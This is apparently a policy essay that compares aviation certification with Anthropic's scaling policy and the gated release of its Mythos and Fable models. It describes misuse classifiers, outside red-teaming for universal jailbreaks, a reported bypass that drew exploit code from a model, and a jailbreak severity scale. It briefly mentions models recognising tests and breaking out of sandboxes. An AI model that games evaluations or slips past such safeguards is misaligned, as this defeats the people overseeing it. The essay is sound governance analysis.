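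The FAA approved the redesign on 19 April 2013, about three months after the grounding. All fifty aircraft had the new battery by early June.

In January 2014, a redesigned battery failed on a Japan Airlines 787 at Narita airport, near Tokyo. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes white smoke rising from beneath the parked aircraft. Preliminary findings indicated that one cell had overheated and vented, and that the enclosure had contained the liquid. The incident shows that Boeing had not eliminated cell failures. It is also encouraging evidence, though from a single case, that a control like the enclosure can contain the damage even if its designers have misunderstood the cause.

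Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the original certification on similar grounds. She told the House subcommittee that one layer of protection had failed during the Japanese flight, but other safeguards and the pilots' training had allowed a safe landing. "This is how the system works," she said. Her defence is less convincing for the Boston fire, which filled part of the cabin with smoke. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said it was fortunate that the aircraft had been on the ground with firefighters nearby.

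### Written conditions and an unwritten assumption

The special conditions gave investigators a standard to judge the battery against. NTSB (2013) briefing slides from early in the investigation list the 2007 document under the battery's certification. Because condition 2 prohibited thermal runaway, investigators could ask what evidence had persuaded the FAA that the battery complied. They traced much of that evidence to one nail test.

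In its safety assessment, Boeing never explicitly stated or justified its most important assumption, that thermal runaway would stay in one cell. No certification document linked each condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and tests. The NTSB concluded that the lack of clear links had probably contributed to the FAA's failure to see that a test was missing.

A specification rule for AI could have the same weakness if it required only a list of controls. Suppose a developer states that a classifier screens every request for exploits. The classifier may work only if attackers cannot split a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests. If the developer must write down that assumption and name the test that supports it, a reviewer is more likely to spot the problem before release.

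The reviewer also needs to know enough to question the answer. The FAA relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to define the battery tests, and it authorised Boeing employees to carry out some of the reviews on its behalf. Proposals to certify AI models the way aircraft are certified face the same difficulty, because developers usually know more about their models than a regulator does. The NTSB recommended that the FAA bring in independent experts as early as possible in a certification programme, because design changes become harder later.

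It also recommended a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway in a battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. Gilligan said the testing Boeing had done for the redesign would become the standard for other lithium-ion batteries. FAA's *Special conditions* (2022) requires safe cell temperatures under all foreseeable operating conditions, while the 2007 text referred to charging, discharging and certain equipment failures. It also requires automatic control of the charging rate for each cell, while the 2007 text required it only for the whole battery.

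## Anthropic's scaling policy: a promise to define later safeguards in advance

The FAA could write conditions for the 787's battery because Boeing had told it which kind of battery to expect. AI developers often do not know what their next model will be able to do. Anthropic tried to address this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for its own models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) specified safeguards for its current models and for the next level of danger. It promised to define each later level by the time its models reached the level below. Anthropic built the safeguards it had specified but later dropped the promise.

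### AI Safety Levels

The policy covered catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which it based loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a capability threshold with safeguards:

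| Level | Capabilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful | A usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, protection of the weights against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or early signs that the model could copy itself and survive without human help | Expert attempts to defeat the safeguards, automated detection of misuse, security that most criminal groups could not break |
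| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

An outsider could have checked some of the ASL-3 safeguards. For example, Anthropic would keep users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. Before release, world-class experts would also have to try and fail to get dangerous help from the model, in a test known as red-teaming. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject. It acknowledged that a model might never pass if anyone could download its weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

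The company drafted five sample tasks for autonomy that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a program that spreads by itself across poorly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

Anthropic also wanted to identify a dangerous model before finishing its training. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods. It aimed to leave a sixfold margin, so that a model that would become dangerous at an effective compute of 6*C* would fail the tests at *C*. If a model passed a test just below *C*, Anthropic would test it again by 4*C*, before it became dangerous.

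Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if the safeguards for a level were not ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

### What Anthropic promised to define

The higher ASLs would describe systems that nobody had built, unlike biosafety levels, which describe existing germs. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it" and thought that detailed rules for every future level would soon be out of date. It therefore promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on".

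That wording seems to cover the whole level, including its safeguards, but Anthropic's list of formal commitments was narrower. In it, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations, the tests that show whether a model has reached that level, before training an ASL-3 model. The policy's summary table added a definition of the ASL-4 capabilities, but not of the safeguards.

If a model came close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. On the narrower reading, the company promised to work out the tests for each level a full level ahead, but the safeguards only when a model approached that level. This is still stricter than the specification rule, whose deadline is release.

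Anthropic sketched what ASL-4 might involve. The model's weights would have to be safe from foreign governments, even with help from many of the company's own employees. Outside auditors would verify the safeguards, and the company would need positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine them. Anthropic warned that the final version was likely to differ greatly from these guesses.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

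Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it made those safeguards less specific. The first version called for dozens of hours of red-teaming, while the new standard was that attackers should be highly unlikely to get consistent help from the model. Like the FAA's second condition for the 787 battery, this standard specified an outcome instead of a control.

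Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, saying nobody yet knew how large a margin was needed. It replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was well below each threshold. If it couldn't make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This was an improvement because fixed tests can miss a new danger. It also put the burden of proof on the developer, as American device law does.

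Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, ended the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. In the change log, Anthropic explains that capabilities do not come in neat groups, so keeping the promise "would add unnecessary complexity". The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that May, roughly when it would have had to fulfil the promise.

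Anthropic partly kept its promise. Version 2.1 of its policy described some of the next level's capabilities in time, adding a threshold above ASL-3 for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy didn't specify the safeguards for that level. It said only that Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 and would add details "in a future update", but Anthropic never added them.

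Anthropic instead made a more modest promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and in any case before it trained or released a model that reached it. This is very close to the specification rule, but it goes further by also covering training.

However, the promise applied only to thresholds on Anthropic's list. The company had named sophisticated cyberattacks as a capability to investigate but had set no threshold or safeguards for them. Version 3.0 removed cyberattacks from the policy in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose most worrying ability was writing exploits.

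Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard. It narrowed that standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could make the change without anyone outside the company accepting it.

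### ASL-3 in practice

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) counts ASL-3 as a success. To meet the standard, it developed more accurate classifiers that check both requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it did this at reasonable cost. It had not established that its models were dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out.

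Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak on these subjects without such a policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same checks. The policy gave them all a common goal. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth so much effort.

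These are insiders' accounts, but they are fairly good evidence that a developer can specify safeguards and then build them. ASL-3 was a relatively easy case, though, because Anthropic was already running a classifier on its models in 2023 and so was improving a control it understood. For much of ASL-4, it had no such control to start from.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

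### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

One of the three main reasons Anthropic gave for the new version was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about biology without being much help to someone trying to make a weapon, so the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

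Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments moved slowly, and ambiguous results were unlikely to change their minds.

A single company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes five levels of security for model weights. The highest level should stop the most capable spy agencies. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

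The ambiguity is a weaker reason for dropping the old commitments than it first appears. It made outsiders harder to convince, but it did not stop Anthropic from switching on the safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for proof that they were needed. The last reason is more serious, because even a cautious company cannot apply a control that does not exist.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic has revised it four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry:

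| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | No training or release | A delay in certain competitive situations; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" one |
| Models that help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Models that help expert teams make such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, without details | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; the industry should have stronger ones |
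| Models that dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, detailed internal records and tests of the model's behaviour; the industry should have stronger security |

Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for a series of later levels, though it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund say the new policy covers only the next level. In an appendix, Anthropic calls a list of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid" and says it would rather describe the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk. It has thus mostly replaced control specifications with safety cases, as Buhl and colleagues had recommended.

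The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two new kinds of document that partly replace the old commitments, lists nonbinding public goals. One goal was for Anthropic's own method of finding jailbreaks to do at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this for its biological weapons classifiers in October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that a goal can motivate a company even if missing it would not stop a release, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

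Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks the argument that its models will not sabotage its work into eight claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Boeing never wrote down its most important assumption about the 787 battery in this way. But Anthropic can publish a Risk Report that finds the risk high and still release the model.

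Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who were giving their own views, at first reacted negatively to version 3.0. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also note that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", since Risk Reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances.

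On balance, they came to see the change more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep. The new reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to them.

### Whether the old policy was a firm promise

Other critics see version 3.0 as a broken promise. Some say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company, and that people chose jobs partly because of it. They object that a commitment is worth little if the company can rewrite it once it becomes inconvenient.

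Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, hoping they would push companies to build safeguards and give governments something to turn into law. Karnofsky considers a rigid commitment dangerous when people understand the risks poorly, because it can force a company to sacrifice a lot for very little safety. Karnofsky does wish the policy's first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

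The documents support the critics' account of 2023. Anthropic put its commitment to pause in bold type. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, and not in response to ordinary competition.

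The case is weaker for later versions. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Anyone who read the footnote knew that the commitment depended on what competitors did. But the summary at the front still stated the commitment without that condition, and most readers would reasonably have relied on that.

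### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. If they decided it had, the company might have had to build very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had an incentive to conclude that the model was still below the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for changing the policy. They add that the footnote on competitors created a similar incentive, because the company could avoid a pause by arguing that its model added little to the existing risk.

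Thresholds that are hard to measure make the problem worse. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company counts doubling the rate of progress as dramatic. In its example, models normally become 9 times more advanced in a year (3 times from more computing power and 3 times from better methods). At double the rate, they would become 81 times more advanced in a year, which equals two normal years of progress.

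To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. This may well be right, but a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could have made the same change, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was behind it.

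Version 3.0 reduces the company's incentive to deny that a model is dangerous, partly by requiring less of the company once it admits the danger. Some of the gain in honesty therefore comes with weaker protection. A specification rule would create a similar incentive, since a developer could avoid it by deciding that a capability was not novel. American medical device law avoids this problem by starting every new type of device in the strictest class and leaving the decision to the FDA.

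### The competition argument

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause commitment is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards while its competitors continue, the public still faces the risk from the competitors' models, and the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that stopped also loses influence and can no longer study the most advanced models to make them safer. The world could end up more dangerous than if that company had carried on. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

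Karnofsky adds that a company pausing alone would probably look alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. A company near the front may also be more persuasive when it asks everyone to slow down, because nobody can accuse it of trying to stop a race it is losing.

The argument depends on competitors being close behind and refusing to follow the careful company's example. It also assumes that the company's influence does more good than its release does harm. Companies are poor judges of that, because most will think of themselves as the responsible one.

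A further problem arises if every company reasons this way. Suppose three developers have similar models, and the chance of a disaster is 4% if one releases its model without adequate controls, 5% if two do, and 6% if all three do. A developer that expects the other two to go ahead may decide that the benefits of release are worth raising the risk from 5% to 6%. If all three decide this, they create a 6% risk that they could have avoided together. In 2023 Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning to prevent a "race to the bottom". It said that the dangers of other companies' models would not make the same dangers acceptable in its own.

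This argument is strong against relying on one company's promise but much weaker against a rule that binds every company. Under American device law or EU food law, a company that delays a release to specify its controls does not lose customers to one that ignores them. Anthropic itself concludes that outside bodies should judge all leading developers' safety arguments and that countries should harmonise their standards.

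A law in one country would still leave foreign competitors free to continue. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are and whether they can sell their models where the rule applies. A common rule also wouldn't create a control that nobody knows how to build. If a model needed RAND's highest level of security, for example, a strict rule would stop every company. Supporters would say this is the rule's purpose, but they would have to justify the delay.

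The competition argument is also weaker against a rule about release than against Anthropic's old policy, which could have stopped training too. A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research and train new ones. The drawback is that such a rule does little to slow that research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks policies against dangerous releases may need to be combined with measures on the pace of development.

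Anthropic has since paused some releases without waiting for a common rule. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. The pause is evidence that a leading developer can hold back its products while its competitors remain free to release theirs. It will take more than a few days to find out how far the company falls behind them as a result.

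## Claude Mythos and Fable: withheld, released, suspended and restored

Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview much as the specification rule would require, although the company's scaling policy no longer covered cyberattacks when it announced the model. In April 2026 it withheld the model from the public because its safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking ability were not ready. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. No law required Anthropic to do this, and probably no AI developer has come closer to following the rule. Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

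### A head start for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

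Restricting access was one control, and the head start was another, because an exploit stops working once people fix the flaw. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). These controls helped organisations outside the project less, since they had to wait for participants to fix software that both used. The controls were also only a temporary solution, because Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models before long.

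### Opus 4.7 as a trial

Anthropic tried its new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. About a week after announcing Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability in particular. It planned to use what it learned from customers to prepare for a wide release of models like Mythos Preview.

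The trial let Anthropic learn from public use without exposing the public to the full hazard. Much of what a developer learns this way should carry over to a stronger model, because requests for ransomware and harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake both look much the same whichever model receives them.

Other lessons may not carry over. Attackers gain less from defeating the safeguards on a weaker model, so they may not try as hard. A stronger model may also carry out attacks in ways the classifier has never seen. GS Yuasa's nail test on the 787 battery had a similar weakness, because the company ran it at a mild temperature. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 also set no pass mark, such as a maximum share of harmful requests the safeguards could miss, so outsiders could not judge whether the trial had succeeded.

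### The controls for Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Fable 5, with safeguards, to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

The safeguards covered biology as well as hacking, partly because of another ability that Anthropic had not explicitly trained. In Anthropic's tests, its models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough.

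Some of the controls were much easier for an outsider to check than others:

| Control at launch | How it worked | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifier | Sent risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, by making requests, because users saw a notice |
| Biology and chemistry classifier | Sent most requests on these subjects to Opus 4.8 | Yes, in the same way |
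| Distillation classifier | Did the same for suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers | Partly, though a realistic test would need many requests |
| Data retention | Kept all traffic for 30 days so that staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests | Only by inspecting Anthropic's systems |
| Limits on frontier AI development | Made the model less effective at this work without telling the user | Hardly at all |

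Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits in the last row would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison believed the company had never announced a silent intervention of this kind before. Secrecy makes a safeguard harder to work around, but it also prevents users from telling whether the model is weak at a task or Anthropic has weakened it. Under the specification rule, a developer could keep such a control secret from users only if someone else outside the company could inspect it.

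### The evidence before release

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks. They found none in over 1,000 hours. Other outside testers found none for long hacking tasks either, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

The institute's result is the most informative of these, because if skilled testers can make progress in a short time, a criminal group with several months might succeed. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. The safeguards therefore depended on monitoring as well as the classifiers.

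Some of the other tests were less demanding. Fable 5 made no progress in one set of hacking tests, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. The model also complied with none of an outside partner's single harmful requests, even when the partner used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Developers can prepare for public techniques most easily, so this result is little evidence of how the model would respond to new ones.

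This was stronger evidence than the weakest version of the rule requires. Outsiders had tried to defeat the controls, and Anthropic published an unfavourable result. But Anthropic, which had a valuable product waiting for release, decided for itself that the evidence was good enough, and no outsider had to agree.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic knew that its classifiers would make mistakes, so it set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. If a classifier scored each request's danger from 0 to 100, blocking everything above 20 instead of 50 would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. A jailbreak that lowered an attacker's score from 90 to 40 would get past a limit of 50 but not a limit of 20.

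The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, called the launch "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer false alarms as testing continued.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected some users much more than others. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine defensive work on responding to and investigating attacks. Biologists lost most of the model's help with their subject, and business customers had to let Anthropic store their data for 30 days.

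### The bypass and the order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

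Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks it over 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

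A failure rate below 1% can still matter if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also show up in the stored data, which is one reason to combine a classifier with data retention.

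On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before broad release.

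### Whether the order was justified

The government argued that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. American officials worried particularly about Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies, and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If so, officials who wanted it withdrawn had few options other than an order.

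Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and many found the same flaws. Every model could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5 normally blocked only as a precaution.

This is a good argument that the reported bypass was not dangerous. Anthropic named the models, so anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The argument is weaker as a reply to the wider worry, because a minor bypass found so soon after release might have been a sign of worse ones. The government could not have known on 12 June how much the technique could bypass.

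A short suspension while experts checked the report was therefore defensible. The order itself is harder to defend because it restricted access by nationality, even though an American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one. It also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to fix software. When the FAA grounded the 787, investigators could compare the battery with written conditions, but no published standard specified what would make Fable 5 safe enough for Anthropic to sell.

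The order was harder to trust because of a political dispute earlier in the year, when the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That does not show that the order was a punishment, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

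### What the classifier was supposed to block

The dispute was partly about whether a control had failed, and Anthropic's launch announcement was too general to settle that. It described the cybersecurity classifier as covering exploitation and "offensive cyber tasks in a broader sense". After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a more precise list:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
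|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; authorised test attacks on a client's network; finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
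| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained seems to belong in the low-risk category, as Anthropic argued. The demonstration code is harder to classify, because the list puts exploit development in the high-risk category and, unlike its entry on finding flaws, makes no exception for exploits that other models could write. Even if the code helped nobody, it was arguably a small failure of a safeguard that Anthropic meant to work.

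If Anthropic had published this list on 9 June, the government and the company could at least have argued about the same standard. A developer following the specification rule should therefore state before release what each control is meant to stop and what it may let through.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Governments and developers also lacked a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

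| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

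Assessors add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain automatically gets level 0. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then could have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rank at level 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

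That is sensible for a single flaw, but the standard then changes as public AI models improve. The incremental-risk test for novelty has the same weakness.

The scale would still have helped in June, because the parties could have argued over one number, the capability gain, and tested weaker models to settle it. A regulator that adopted the scale would also have to decide who assigns scores and at what level a developer must withdraw its model. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid.

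### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it did not yet know how to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Over the following weeks it rewrote the rules that guide its classifier, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

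In Anthropic's tests, the 7 August update reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

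The original safeguards would have made a bad permanent standard. Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, imagines a rule requiring them for every new model, which would prevent people from asking about their own health or an undergraduate course. American medical device law already turns the first company's controls into requirements for its competitors. An AI regulator that did the same would need to require protection against the hazard while allowing more precise safeguards.

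Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. It could look for software flaws, but Anthropic still rerouted requests to write exploits, carry out test attacks or scan compiled programs for flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, remained limited to vetted partners. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

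The number of blocked requests fell with each update:

| Change | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| August update to Fable 5 | – | About 85% fewer reroutes |
| Fable 5.1, compared with Fable 5 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Anthropic's programming tool | August safeguards kept |
| Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks | About 40% fewer blocks |

Anthropic measured these figures in different ways, but if they are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks roughly 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did before September (0.4 × 0.4) and roughly 9% as many biology requests as at launch (0.15 × 0.6).

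Blocked requests can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because it allows more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September fall to a rule change that permits looking for flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

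Only tests with harmful requests can support that statement. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran such tests itself, commissioned two outside organisations to run them, and used automated attacks by the testing company Gray Swan. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is encouraging, but critical is the highest level on Anthropic's own scale, so the result does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks.

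Anthropic also loosened its data retention rules. It developed a replacement system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure, where automated monitoring can still check it for misuse. But from September until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. These customers were presumably established businesses, which are less likely to be attackers, though someone could steal an employee's account.

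### Different safeguards for different people

A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. A classifier whose output is based only on the request has to block both or allow both. Trusted-access programmes avoid this problem by checking who the user is.

The Cyber Verification Program began with Opus 4.7. On 6 October Anthropic expanded it to include the Mythos models, with three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, lets approved researchers use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional biology, while the other safeguards stay in place.

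These programmes make strict public safeguards less burdensome, so a developer can keep them in place for longer. They also let a private company decide which researchers and defenders get the best tools. Anthropic offers a partial alternative for cybersecurity. According to Pogorelec, business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed.

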